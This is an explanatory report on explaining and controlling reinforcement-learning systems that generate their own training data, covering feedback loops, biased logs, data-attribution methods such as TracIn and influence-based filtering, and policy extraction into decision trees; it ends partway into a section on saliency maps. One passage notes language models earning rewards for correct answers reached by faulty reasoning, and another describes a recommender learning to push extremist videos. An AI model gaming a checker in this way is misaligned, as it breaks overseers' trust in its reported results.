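# Transparency and control in reinforcement learning when the system generates its own training data

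## How reinforcement learning makes its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well they worked. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train the language models behind chatbots. The system has to act to learn which actions earn high rewards, because nobody gives it a list of correct ones, and the results become its training data.

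Reinforcement learning is useful where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down in advance how to get it. It also makes it harder to explain why a system did something, and to correct or stop it. An engineer who finds a fault in an ordinary image classifier can search the dataset for the examples responsible. In reinforcement learning, an earlier version of the same system produced the dataset, and that version was itself shaped by data from a still earlier one.

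### The learning cycle

Reinforcement learning is usually described as a loop between an agent, the system that learns and acts, and its environment, everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent is in a situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in a given state. A rollout is a record of the states, actions and rewards from one run of the policy. Training aims to find a policy whose rollouts have a high total reward, and most methods give later rewards somewhat less weight than earlier ones.

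*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from Berkeley, explains these terms with an imaginary video app. A video plays when the user opens the app, and another follows when the user swipes or reaches the end. The state is the record of what this user has watched and skipped. The action is the choice of the next video, and the reward could be the time the user spends watching. A designer could write the policy by hand, for example "show recent videos on the topic this user most often watches to the end". With reinforcement learning, the designer supplies only the reward and the general form of the policy. The training algorithm recommends videos, measures the watch time and adjusts the policy to increase it.

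The adjusted policy then recommends different videos, and so collects different data. A formula from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview of the field, shows exactly where this happens. Leaving the rewards aside, the probability of a rollout τ with states s and actions a is

p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor is the probability of starting in state s₀, and the last is the probability that the environment moves to a particular next state after a particular action. The environment determines both. The middle factor, π_θ, is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ. Training changes θ, so each training step also changes the probability of every rollout the system might record next.

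Supervised learning has no such term. A supervised model for the same app would learn from a table of videos and past watch-times to predict watch-time from a video's length, topic and popularity. The table stays the same however badly the model predicts during training. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, draws the same contrast and adds that the number of training examples in reinforcement learning has no fixed limit, because the process keeps generating them.

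The line between supervised and reinforcement learning is less clear in practice. Gilbert and colleagues concede that a supervised model can fall into the same cycle if its owner keeps retraining it on data from its own use. They also note that, at the time of writing, the big social media sites mostly used supervised models trained on users' watch histories. Much of what follows therefore applies to systems that nobody markets as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, though, the cycle is part of the method and often runs many times a day without anyone deciding to start it.

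### Fresh data, old data and language models

On-policy data come from the version of the policy currently being trained. All other data are off-policy, such as rollouts from earlier versions or demonstrations by people. Many off-policy methods store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it repeatedly. The most extreme case is offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset with no new interaction, so the policy cannot affect its own data during training.

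This report refers often to two algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Both run the policy and estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average action in that situation. They then raise the probability of the actions with positive advantage. PPO usually makes these estimates using a second network, the critic, which predicts the total reward still to come from each state. PPO also limits how far one round of updates can move the policy.

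GRPO has a language model write several answers to the same prompt and scores each answer against the others, without using a critic. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO rescales these differences and uses them to update the policy. If all four answers are right, every difference is zero and the group has no effect on the policy through its rewards. The same correct answer can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on the other answers the model wrote.

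According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, both algorithms update the model from recently generated samples and keep no replay buffer. After the first update on a batch of rollouts, the rest of the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, so training is no longer strictly on-policy.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) explains that for a language model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the text the model adds to it. The model trains on text it wrote itself, and the reward for that text can come from a learned reward model or an automatic checker. In training on human feedback, people judge samples of the model's output, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements. The policy writes completions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm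 updates the policy. Nobody has the true reward function, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats as the main departure from the standard setting. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker replaces the reward model. It might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a program against a set of tests, and the model receives a reward if the answer or program passes.

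### Chance actions and actions never tried

A policy that always took the action with the best record so far would stop learning about the other actions. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they lead to. The simplest method is the ε-greedy rule, in which the system picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

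Suppose a user asks why the video app suggested a film about bagpipes. The correct answer may be that the policy picked it at random, in which case an explanation based on the user's history would be false. To identify such cases, an analyst needs the action probability, the probability with which the policy chose the logged action, recorded at the time of the decision. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two actions. When their estimated rewards are 1 and 9, an ε-greedy rule picks the weaker one with probability 0.05, and it does the same when the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1. Under a softer rule that ties the probability of an action to its estimated reward, the probability is about 0 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. A log entry that shows only the weaker action could therefore mean a deliberate random trial, a near tie, or something that should almost never have happened.

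A worse gap in the log is that it contains nothing about actions the system never tried. The handwritten policy above, which always shows a user's favourite topic, could run for years and collect millions of entries without any evidence of whether that user would have enjoyed a cooking video. Someone has to change what the policy does to get that evidence.

### An accurate log with a biased average

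The system tries some actions once or twice and then drops them. The records of these actions have an unusual defect, which a very small example can show.

Suppose a system chooses between two options, A and B, each of which succeeds with probability 0.5. It tries each once, then gives a third try to the one with the better record, or tosses a coin if they are tied. To find the success rate we should expect the log to show for A, we can start with the first two tries, which have four equally likely outcomes.

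| First try of A | First try of B | Third try goes to | Expected recorded rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | A or B, by coin toss | ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 1 = 0.875 |
| Success | Failure | A | 0.75 |
| Failure | Success | B | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | A or B, by coin toss | ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0 = 0.125 |

The 0.75 is an average, because a second try after a success is equally likely to leave a record of two out of two or one out of two. A second try after a failure likewise averages 0.25. The mean of the four rows is 1.75 ÷ 4 = 0.4375, and B has the same mean by symmetry, so both options look worse than they are.

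This happens because the system usually retries an option that starts well, and the retry pulls its record back towards 0.5. An option that starts badly is often not retried, so its zero stays in the log. If the system retried A regardless of the results, the four rows would be 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average would be exactly 0.5.

Every entry in this log is accurate, and pooling every try of A from thousands of repeats of the experiment would give a success rate of 0.5. But an operator normally has the log from only one run, and the natural estimate, successes divided by tries, is too low on average.

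*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this bias is general. In its version of the example, ties go to the first option, and that option's average has a bias of −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true success rates. When both rates are 0.5, the bias is −0.0625, the same shortfall as with the coin toss. The theorem covers any number of options and rounds under two conditions. First, a better record never makes the system less likely to choose an option, other things being equal. Second, when the system passes over an option, that option's results do not influence which of the others it picks. The average for every option is then either too low or correct, and it is correct only if the number of tries does not depend on the results. The ε-greedy rule meets both conditions, as do common methods that deliberately favour options with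 few tries.

The size of the bias depends on the method. In simulations with three options, Nie and colleagues found that a method that kept returning to the best option soon removed the bias for that option. With the purely greedy rule, that bias levelled off but did not disappear. Inferior options could remain underrated under both methods. A later paper, *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), reports 10,000 repetitions of a test with three options and 200 draws, in which all three averages were again too low. That result assumes that the experimenter fixes the number of draws beforehand. Stopping when the figures look good creates a different problem.

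These results are for bandits, the simplest setting, in which an action earns a reward but does not affect the next situation. They also assume that each option's true success rate stays constant. Recommenders do not fit either assumption very well, so the formula should not be applied to them. The mechanism still applies wherever early results determine which options are tried again, because the amount of evidence about an option then depends on its earlier results.

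### Data that shift under the learner

Statistical methods tend to assume that examples are independent and come from one stable source. Rollouts violate both assumptions because each state follows from the action before it, and each update to the policy changes which states turn up.

*Not All Transitions Matter* (2026), a study of PPO, describes how the changing data affects the critic. Training on one rollout reduces the critic's error on the states in that rollout. The policy then changes and visits other states, whose values the critic has not yet learned to estimate. When the critic is later tested on the first rollout, its error there is high again. Since PPO uses the critic to compute advantage estimates, these errors affect the next policy and the data it collects. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the training targets change too, because many methods train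 a network towards values that the same network helped to compute.

A replay buffer steadies training by mixing older experience into the data. *Learning to Play* recommends one to reduce the short-term risk that a policy gets stuck by training on its own recent behaviour, but warns against making it too large, because a system sometimes needs to forget bad behaviour. The buffer both helps and hinders anyone trying to trace a behaviour to its source. It preserves old experience that a purely on-policy method would have thrown away, but it also means that a single update may draw on data from many past versions of the policy.

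Explanation methods for reinforcement learning have lagged behind partly for this reason. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) found that most work on explaining AI systems dealt with supervised learning. They attributed this to the unstable data, delayed rewards, and the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions led to a late success.

### Feedback loops

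Data that keeps changing would be a nuisance even in a closed simulator. Outside one, the system's actions also change the people and institutions that supply its data. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, all of which occur in a video recommender.

In control feedback, the policy reacts to what it observes. For example, when a user skips two football clips, the recommender offers music. Only the policy's input has changed, not its parameters. A thermostat does the same thing when it switches on the furnace as the room cools, and engineers understood such loops long before machine learning.

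Behavioural feedback is the change in the policy itself as it learns from results. If music holds users longer than football, training shifts the recommender towards music, for this user and perhaps for many others. In the paper's example, someone begins to watch violent extremist videos on YouTube, the system learns to offer more of them, and eventually that person sees little else. It is unclear who is responsible, because the user chose some of the videos, the company chose the reward, and the training algorithm used that reward to learn from the user's choices while the product was in use.

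Exogenous feedback passes through the world outside the system's formal description. For example, video makers notice what the recommender promotes and turn to outrage and conspiracy because these get attention. This changes the stock of available videos, which the designers may have treated as a fixed part of the environment. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a news recommender that rewards clicks leads editors to write clickbait headlines. No one could tell from a log of the recommender's own states, actions and rewards why the headlines changed.

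According to Lambert and colleagues, the current parameters, the stored data and the environment therefore jointly determine how the system develops. Changing any one of them alters the system's future behaviour, which makes it hard to trace a failure back to its cause. The difficulty varies a lot between systems. A language model in RLVR training on a fixed set of mathematics problems has control and behavioural feedback, but its answers do not change the problems. Failures are much harder to trace in a recommender with millions of users and thousands of people competing for their attention.

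### What transparency and control mean here

Transparency means being able to tell why the system took an action and which data led it to behave that way. An engineer might establish that a recommender offered a video because the user had just watched three like it, but still not know which past rollouts taught the policy to respond like that. Control means that an operator can limit the system, correct it or stop it. Control does not strictly require transparency, since an operator can switch off a system they don't understand, but it is harder to correct such a system without breaking something else.

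Researchers have taken four broad approaches. The first is data attribution, which estimates how much a particular experience in the training data contributed to a model's behaviour. Its users must decide whether, after removing an experience, to keep all later data as recorded (fixed-log replay) or have the changed system gather it again (recollection). The second explains the trained policy without its history, by identifying what in the present situation drives its choices. The third records the loop between the policy and its training data, using logs of actions and their probabilities, saved versions of the policy, and documents such as the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose. The fourth restricts that loop by limiting which actions the system may explore, training it offline on a fixed dataset, or making sure that people can still interrupt it while it learns.

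## Tracing behaviour to individual experiences

Suppose a walking robot starts to fall more often as training continues. Its developer can change the reward or the algorithm and retrain it, which is slow and may not help. She could instead use data attribution to look for the experiences that made the falls more likely, find out what is wrong with them and remove them.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Snapshot of Influence* that the data a system generates for itself probably contain mistakes, yet standard algorithms treat all the data alike. Better data could therefore improve training even if the algorithm stayed the same. Hu and colleagues also argue that other explanations of reinforcement learning often lack the detail a developer needs to intervene. A list of harmful experiences might show her what to change, unlike a picture of the pixels a policy responds to.

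### TracIn

Many attribution methods for reinforcement learning build on TracIn. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn for supervised learning. In that setting, each example has a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on it. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. To learn from an example, the training algorithm subtracts a small multiple of its gradient from the parameters.

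That step also changes the loss on every other example. If the algorithm trains on example z at step t, the loss on a test example z′ falls by approximately

ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

where w stands for the parameters, η for the step size and ∇ℓ for the gradient. The dot means that we multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add up the results. TracIn sums this quantity over all the steps that used z:

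TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), over all t with zₜ = z

Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.01 and a test example has gradient (2, 1). The dot product of this gradient with that of a training example with gradient (1, 3) is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so one step on the training example lowers the test loss by about 0.05. For a training example with gradient (−2, 1), the dot product is −4 + 1 = −3, so one step raises the test loss by about 0.03. That step moves the second parameter in a helpful direction, but it moves the first parameter, which affects the test loss more, in the wrong direction.

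Real models train on batches of examples, and replaying every step would take too much computation. The practical version of TracIn therefore adds up the dot products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of one example per step unrealistic, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

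Garima and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after giving 10% of the training images a wrong label. They ranked the images by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods. However, when an image is paired with itself, the dot product is the squared length of its gradient. The test therefore shows that mislabelled images have large gradients, which is weaker than showing that TracIn can measure the effect of one image on another. In a more relevant check on handwritten digits, the predicted change in a test image's loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

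### Why it does not carry over directly

Developers could find out how an experience affected a system by retraining the system without it, but Hu and colleagues reject this because doing so for every experience would take too much computation. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an experience without retraining. They usually assume that the final parameters minimise the loss on a fixed dataset, but reinforcement learning has no such dataset.

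TracIn follows the training steps and doesn't need that assumption, but it takes the list of training examples as given. Suppose the video app tries one cooking video on a user who has never seen one. The user watches to the end, the policy shifts towards cooking, and the next round of data contains forty cooking videos. TracIn would credit each of the forty with its own effect on the parameters, but it would credit the original video with only one small update, ignoring its role in producing the other forty.

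The missing effect is hard to add because the system draws its actions at random, so the next round's data can't be directly differentiated with respect to the current round's parameters. Hu and colleagues warn that the resulting errors may compound exponentially over rounds. There is also no natural test example, because the situations in which a policy needs to do well depend on the policy itself, whereas a supervised model has a fixed test set.

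### One round at a time

Their solution is to run attribution separately for each round of PPO. In their standard experiments, each round started with 2,048 new records, and the algorithm made ten passes through them. The data stay fixed during those passes, so TracIn can be used within a round.

The unit of attribution is a record, meaning one step of a rollout. It contains the state, the action, the reward, the logarithm of the action probability, the critic's estimate of the state's value and the advantage estimate. Hu and colleagues replace the loss on a test example with one of two targets. To explain why the policy takes action a in state s, they use

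f_action(θ) = log π_θ(a | s)

To find out which records helped the policy earn more reward, they use

f_return(θ) = the average of log π_θ(a | s) × Â(s, a) over states and actions from the policy at the start of the round

Here Â is the advantage estimate. This target rises when the policy makes actions with positive estimates more likely and those with negative estimates less likely. It is used in place of the expected return, the total reward the policy would be expected to earn, which is too noisy to use directly. The buffer also serves as the test data because it already contains actions from the starting policy.

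The influence of record i is then

Iᵢ = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L_PPO(θⱼ, zᵢ)

where the sum covers the updates in that round that used the record, and L_PPO is the objective that PPO tries to increase. A positive score means the record helped the target, and a negative score means it did harm.

The return target is awkward because it evaluates records using the same buffer and advantage estimates that produced them. At the start of a round, leaving aside the critic's own training, a record's return score essentially measures how well its effect on the policy agrees with the buffer's average effect. A record with a badly wrong advantage estimate will therefore stand out only if the other estimates are mostly right. Hu and colleagues reply that errors in single records matter less in the aggregate, and that the target is reliable as long as PPO is making progress.

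### Harmful and helpful records

FrozenLake is a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a hole. Hu and colleagues examined the 100 records with the most negative return scores in one early round. Some were moves away from the goal with a positive advantage estimate, and others were moves towards it with a negative one. In MiniGrid, another navigation task, harmful records also showed the agent moving away from its goal with positive advantage estimates.

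For FrozenLake they also measured the errors by comparing each advantage estimate with an average of the rewards that followed that action across many trajectories. Many of the most harmful records had an estimate with the wrong sign, and the errors were large. The advantage estimates are therefore something specific a developer can repair, though the measurement covers only one very simple environment.

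The action target can show how a particular habit forms. In Highway, a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues traced how the agent learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations that resembled the target, with a car close ahead. Towards the end, most scores fell to nearly zero and noise largely determined the ranking. The same three phases occurred in Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

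The change was measured by how much the scores differed between similar situations. The difference was large at first, dropped in the middle phase and stayed low. The fully trained network was used to decide which situations were similar, so the drop shows that the scores came to match that network's groupings, which may not be the ones a person would choose. The explanation found for a behaviour also depends on which round is examined. An engineer who examines only the last round may find little except noise, even if the habit formed from clear examples much earlier.

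### Filtering records during training

To test whether records with negative return scores harmed training, Hu and colleagues removed them from a single round and repeated the training from the same starting policy. This usually produced a better policy than the full buffer did, whereas removing a similar number of records at random usually produced a worse one. But in one round of Highway, in which ordinary PPO's performance had dropped, removing the negative records gave a worse result, as one would expect if the buffer's average had become unreliable.

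Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) repeats the procedure throughout training:

1. The current policy fills the buffer.
2. The algorithm scores every record for its effect on the return target, using only the parameters at the start of the round to save time.
3. It removes a chosen share of the records with negative scores, starting with the worst.
4. PPO trains on the rest, and the new policy fills the next buffer.

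Across six environments, IIF needed 20–67% fewer rounds than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. Hu and colleagues tried removing several different shares of the negative records in each environment and reported the best result, which favours IIF in the comparison, although almost every share they tried improved on ordinary PPO. Removing all the negative records often worked less well than removing some of them. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, removing an eighth of them saved 28% of the rounds on average, while removing all of them saved only 9%. The effects of records don't simply add up, so removing many at once can have effects that their separate scores don't predict.

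Hu and colleagues also tried looking directly for wrong advantage estimates, which might be simpler if those are the main problem. This worked about as well as IIF in FrozenLake, but in MiniGrid it was no better than ordinary PPO and sometimes worse. MiniGrid has many more states, so the buffer rarely contains enough visits to any one state to work out the correct advantage.

### Choosing data for language models

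Hu and colleagues also used IIF to make GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, produce less toxic text. Each record was a prompt with the model's whole continuation, and the reward came from an automatic toxicity detector. IIF removed about half the data in each round, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. It also needed less than half as many rounds, so training took about a quarter of the time, and the final reward was higher. Toxicity also fell on a different set of prompts, as measured by a different detector. The larger gain came from a version of IIF that scored each continuation as a whole. With the original return target, IIF improved faster than ordinary PPO at first but finished level with it.

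A language model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and a checker that tests only the answer will still reward it. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, tried to catch such cases with a method called I-PPO. They calculated the gradient that would make the model more likely to write a separate set of worked solutions that people prefer. I-PPO scores each whole rollout by how well its gradient aligns with this one. It removes rollouts whose gradients point the other way and gives more weight to those that align best.

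Shu and colleagues trained five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. I-PPO gave statistically significant gains in 36 of 45 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model answered 46% correctly with I-PPO, up from 40% with PPO. Removing half the rollouts at random gave worse results than I-PPO, so the gain did not come from smaller buffers alone. Some of the gain may still come from the worked solutions, which ordinary PPO does not use at this stage.

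They then used GPT-4o to label the reasoning in rollouts with correct answers. On a sample of 100, its labels matched human judgement 93% of the time. Faulty logic, nonsense and skipped steps were more common in the rollouts that I-PPO removed, but also appeared in those it kept. The scores could help a developer decide which rollouts to read, though a positive score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

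Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, attribute performance on a validation set to training prompts. A prompt has no gradient until the model has answered it, and answering is slow. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, writing a batch of answers took about 320 seconds, compared with 36 for the calculations that follow. To avoid repeating this step during training, Zhu and colleagues have the starting model answer every prompt several times beforehand. They reuse those answers throughout, reweighting them by how likely the current model would be to write the same text. This works reasonably well only while the current model stays close to the starting one.

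The CROPI method divides training into stages and selects the most influential 10% of prompts for each. With the small model, it reached 69.5% on its two target benchmarks after 500 steps, while training on all the prompts took 1,000 steps to reach the same score. On four other benchmarks, CROPI was slightly behind training on all the prompts at 500 steps and ahead at 1,000. Its influence scores are less useful for explaining a behaviour, because they identify a helpful question but not which of the model's answers to it mattered.

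CROPI reselects training data as the model changes. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026) also argues for updating the selection during training rather than choosing a subset once beforehand. The evidence for both CROPI and I-PPO is mainly that the selected data train a better model, which does not establish that the scores find the cause of a particular behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that much of the apparent signal in GRPO training came from confounds such as gradient size.

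### Replay buffers and offline datasets

A score from a single round covers only the updates in that round, so in the cooking example it would still leave out the forty later videos. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores therefore have no clear counterfactual meaning and can't be read as estimates of how the system would have turned out without the record. *RL-IF* (2026) attempts to track influence beyond the local round.

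In a system with a replay buffer, the same experience can affect updates over a much longer period. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, built a system that makes this influence easier to measure. Single experiences had negligible effects, so they used groups of 5,000. The system's policy and its Q-function, which estimates the future reward of an action, each contain 20 small networks, and each group of experiences trains a random selection of about half of them. To estimate how the system would perform without a group, they switched off the networks trained on it and ran the rest. They took the change in performance as the group's influence.

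In tests on four simulated robots, Q-function networks that had trained on an experience predicted it better than networks that had not more than 90% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since networks should fit the data they train on. The time saving is less debatable. For a simulated humanoid, Hiraoka and colleagues estimated that retraining without each group of experiences in turn would take more than 460 days, while their method took about 39 hours.

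They also used it to repair policies. In the two worst of ten training runs with Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average return was about 1,000. Switching off the networks that had learned from the most harmful group of experiences raised it above 3,000. Some of these experiences showed the robot stumbling or falling. The search took a lot of computation, because measuring the return of each altered policy required up to 3 million extra steps in the simulator.

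The method also changes how the system learns, so it can't explain a system already trained in the usual way. Switching off the networks for one group removes part of what the system learned from other groups too. Even a perfect separation would only amount to fixed-log replay, because the whole system had already learned from the group when it chose the later actions, and the remaining networks trained on the results of those actions.

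Offline reinforcement learning avoids that last problem, since the policy collects no data during training. Removing part of the dataset and retraining therefore measures the actual effect of the removal, apart from chance variation between training runs. Deshmukh and colleagues used this to attribute a policy's decisions to trajectories, as whole rollouts are usually called in this literature. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, tested their method on a grid world, three Atari games and a simulated running robot. The method converts each trajectory into a list of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters. For each cluster, it trains a new policy without that cluster's data and compares the new policy's decisions with the original's. As *Know your Trajectory* (2025) explains, the most important clusters are those whose removal changes the policy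 most.

According to *TREX* (2026), the reason for using whole trajectories is that a decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences. But a long trajectory can contain several behaviours. If a driver overtakes, brakes and then parks, it doesn't help much to learn that the whole journey influenced a later decision to brake. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides offline trajectories into segments that each show one behaviour, and attributes actions to those segments.

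## Explaining the policy instead of its data

A developer may want to know which training experiences led a robot to fall, but someone standing next to it more urgently wants to know why it is turning towards the stairs. Tracing that behaviour to individual experiences is slow because training may have taken millions of updates, and the data may no longer exist.

The bystander may not need the history. In a given state, the current parameters fix the probability of every action, so two robots with identical parameters will behave alike in the same situation, whatever data each learned from. People can also test an explanation of the present policy by changing the situation and checking whether the action changes as the explanation predicts.

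### Matching the method to the question

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and how. A method may explain the whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action. An engineer deciding whether to approve the robot needs to understand the policy, an investigator looking into a fall needs to understand the sequence that led to it, and the bystander only needs to know why the robot turned.

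Researchers have not agreed on how to classify methods for explaining a policy. Saulières reports that Puiutta and Veith took their classification from work on classifiers. They sorted explanations by whether they cover one decision or the whole model, and by whether people can read the model as built or need a separate explanation after training. Milani and colleagues have a category that includes methods for showing the past experiences behind a behaviour, so in their scheme data attribution is one way to explain a policy.

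Saulières lists 54 works that train a readable policy from the start and 34 that fit a readable substitute to an existing policy. A policy trained to be readable needs no separate explanation, but a substitute can disagree with the policy it is supposed to explain, which causes many of the problems described below.

### Splitting the value of an action

Many systems choose the action with the highest Q-value, or estimated future reward. A Q-value of 10 for one video and 8 for another shows which the policy prefers, but not why. Reward decomposition splits the reward into types that people understand and learns a separate Q-value for each:

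Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a)

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that the value functions for each type of reward add up to the overall value function, with weights if the designer values some types more than others. The proof requires only that the total reward is a weighted sum of those types and that every value function is calculated for the same policy from then on.

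Suppose the video app's reward combines watch time, return visits and a penalty for complaints. The app has to choose between a cooking video and a football clip, and its estimates are as follows.

| Reward type | Cooking | Football | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Return visits | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Complaints | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | +2 |

The policy picks cooking despite a lower predicted watch time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) shortens such tables to a minimum sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the advantage in return visits (+4) alone outweighs the loss of watch time (−3), so the explanation can leave out complaints.

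The designer has to choose the reward types, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places this step before learning starts. The types are fairly obvious in a strategy game. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) suggests damage to enemies and damage to allies, which a viewer can compare as bars on a chart. If a language model's only reward is a pass or fail from a checker, that reward can't be split into types.

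The numbers in the table are also predictions. If the app has never shown this user a cooking video, the 5 for return visits comes from data on other users. The explanation would then correctly describe why the policy chose cooking, even though the predicted 5 could be quite wrong for this user.

### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. An engineer can extract a tree from a network by running the network, recording its action in each state and training the tree to predict those actions.

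With this procedure, one mistake by the tree can lead to many more. It can take the tree into a state that the network never visited, where the tree has no relevant training and may make a mistake at every remaining step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case of T²ε expected mistakes, where T is the number of steps and ε is the tree's error rate on the states that the network visits. If the tree disagrees with the network in 0.1% of those states, the worst case over 100 steps is 100² × 0.001 = 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

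Their solution, DAgger, trains the tree on states that the tree itself reaches:

1. The network acts, and a first tree learns from the recorded states and actions.
2. The tree acts, and its mistakes lead it into new states.
3. For each state the tree visited, the network supplies the action it would have taken.
4. A new tree learns from all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

If the final tree errs in 0.1% of the states it visits, it makes only 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps. Extraction therefore has the same difficulty as reinforcement learning, because the tree's actions determine which data are needed to train it.

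*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapts DAgger into a method called VIPER, which concentrates on states where a mistake does more harm. VIPER samples each state in proportion to the gap in value between the network's choice and the worst action. A state whose actions are worth 10 and 0 therefore appears ten times as often as one whose actions are worth 10 and 9. DAgger's formal guarantees do not hold for decision trees, but the weighting worked well in practice. On the video game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

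Small trees also allow proofs about how a policy behaves. VIPER produced a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall. The tree played perfectly in 50 test runs, but an automatic solver found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree, then used the solver to prove that the repaired tree never loses.

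The original network did not have this fault, although it may have had others. If the tree replaces the network, this difference doesn't matter, because the engineers have repaired and checked the policy that will run. If the tree is only meant to explain the network, readers will learn about a fault that the network does not have.

Another obstacle is that trees can be too large to read in full. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 questions at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person can still follow a single decision, which takes at most 15 or 20 questions, so a large tree may explain individual actions better than it explains the whole policy.

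*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model write explanations based on a DAgger tree. The explanations are easier to read than the tree, but they can be wrong about the network wherever the tree disagrees with it. Some networks can't be approximated well by any tree of reasonable size, and the extracted tree then performs poorly, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out.

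### Selected and counterfactual trajectories

A policy summary shows people a few trajectories or critical states, so they don't have to watch thousands of runs. Random clips would mostly show the robot walking uneventfully. It would be better to show the moments when a wrong action would reduce future reward the most, which VIPER's measure can identify. Such a summary shows how the robot recovers from a stumble, though viewers might overestimate how often it stumbles.

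Summaries work well alongside explanations of single decisions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2023) combines the two, so a viewer can see the general strategy as well as the rewards behind a particular choice.

A counterfactual explanation describes how a situation would have to differ for the policy to act differently. For example, the robot might have gone straight on if the door ahead had been open. An engineer can put that changed situation into a simulator, let the policy run and show the resulting trajectory. The policy stays the same, unlike in recollection, where the system learns again from different data. The explanation can only be as accurate as the simulator. Saulières notes that such methods are still under-represented in the field.

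### Heat maps and the stories told from them

When a policy takes images as input, a saliency map colours the parts that most affect its output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the output changes and repeat this across the whole image.

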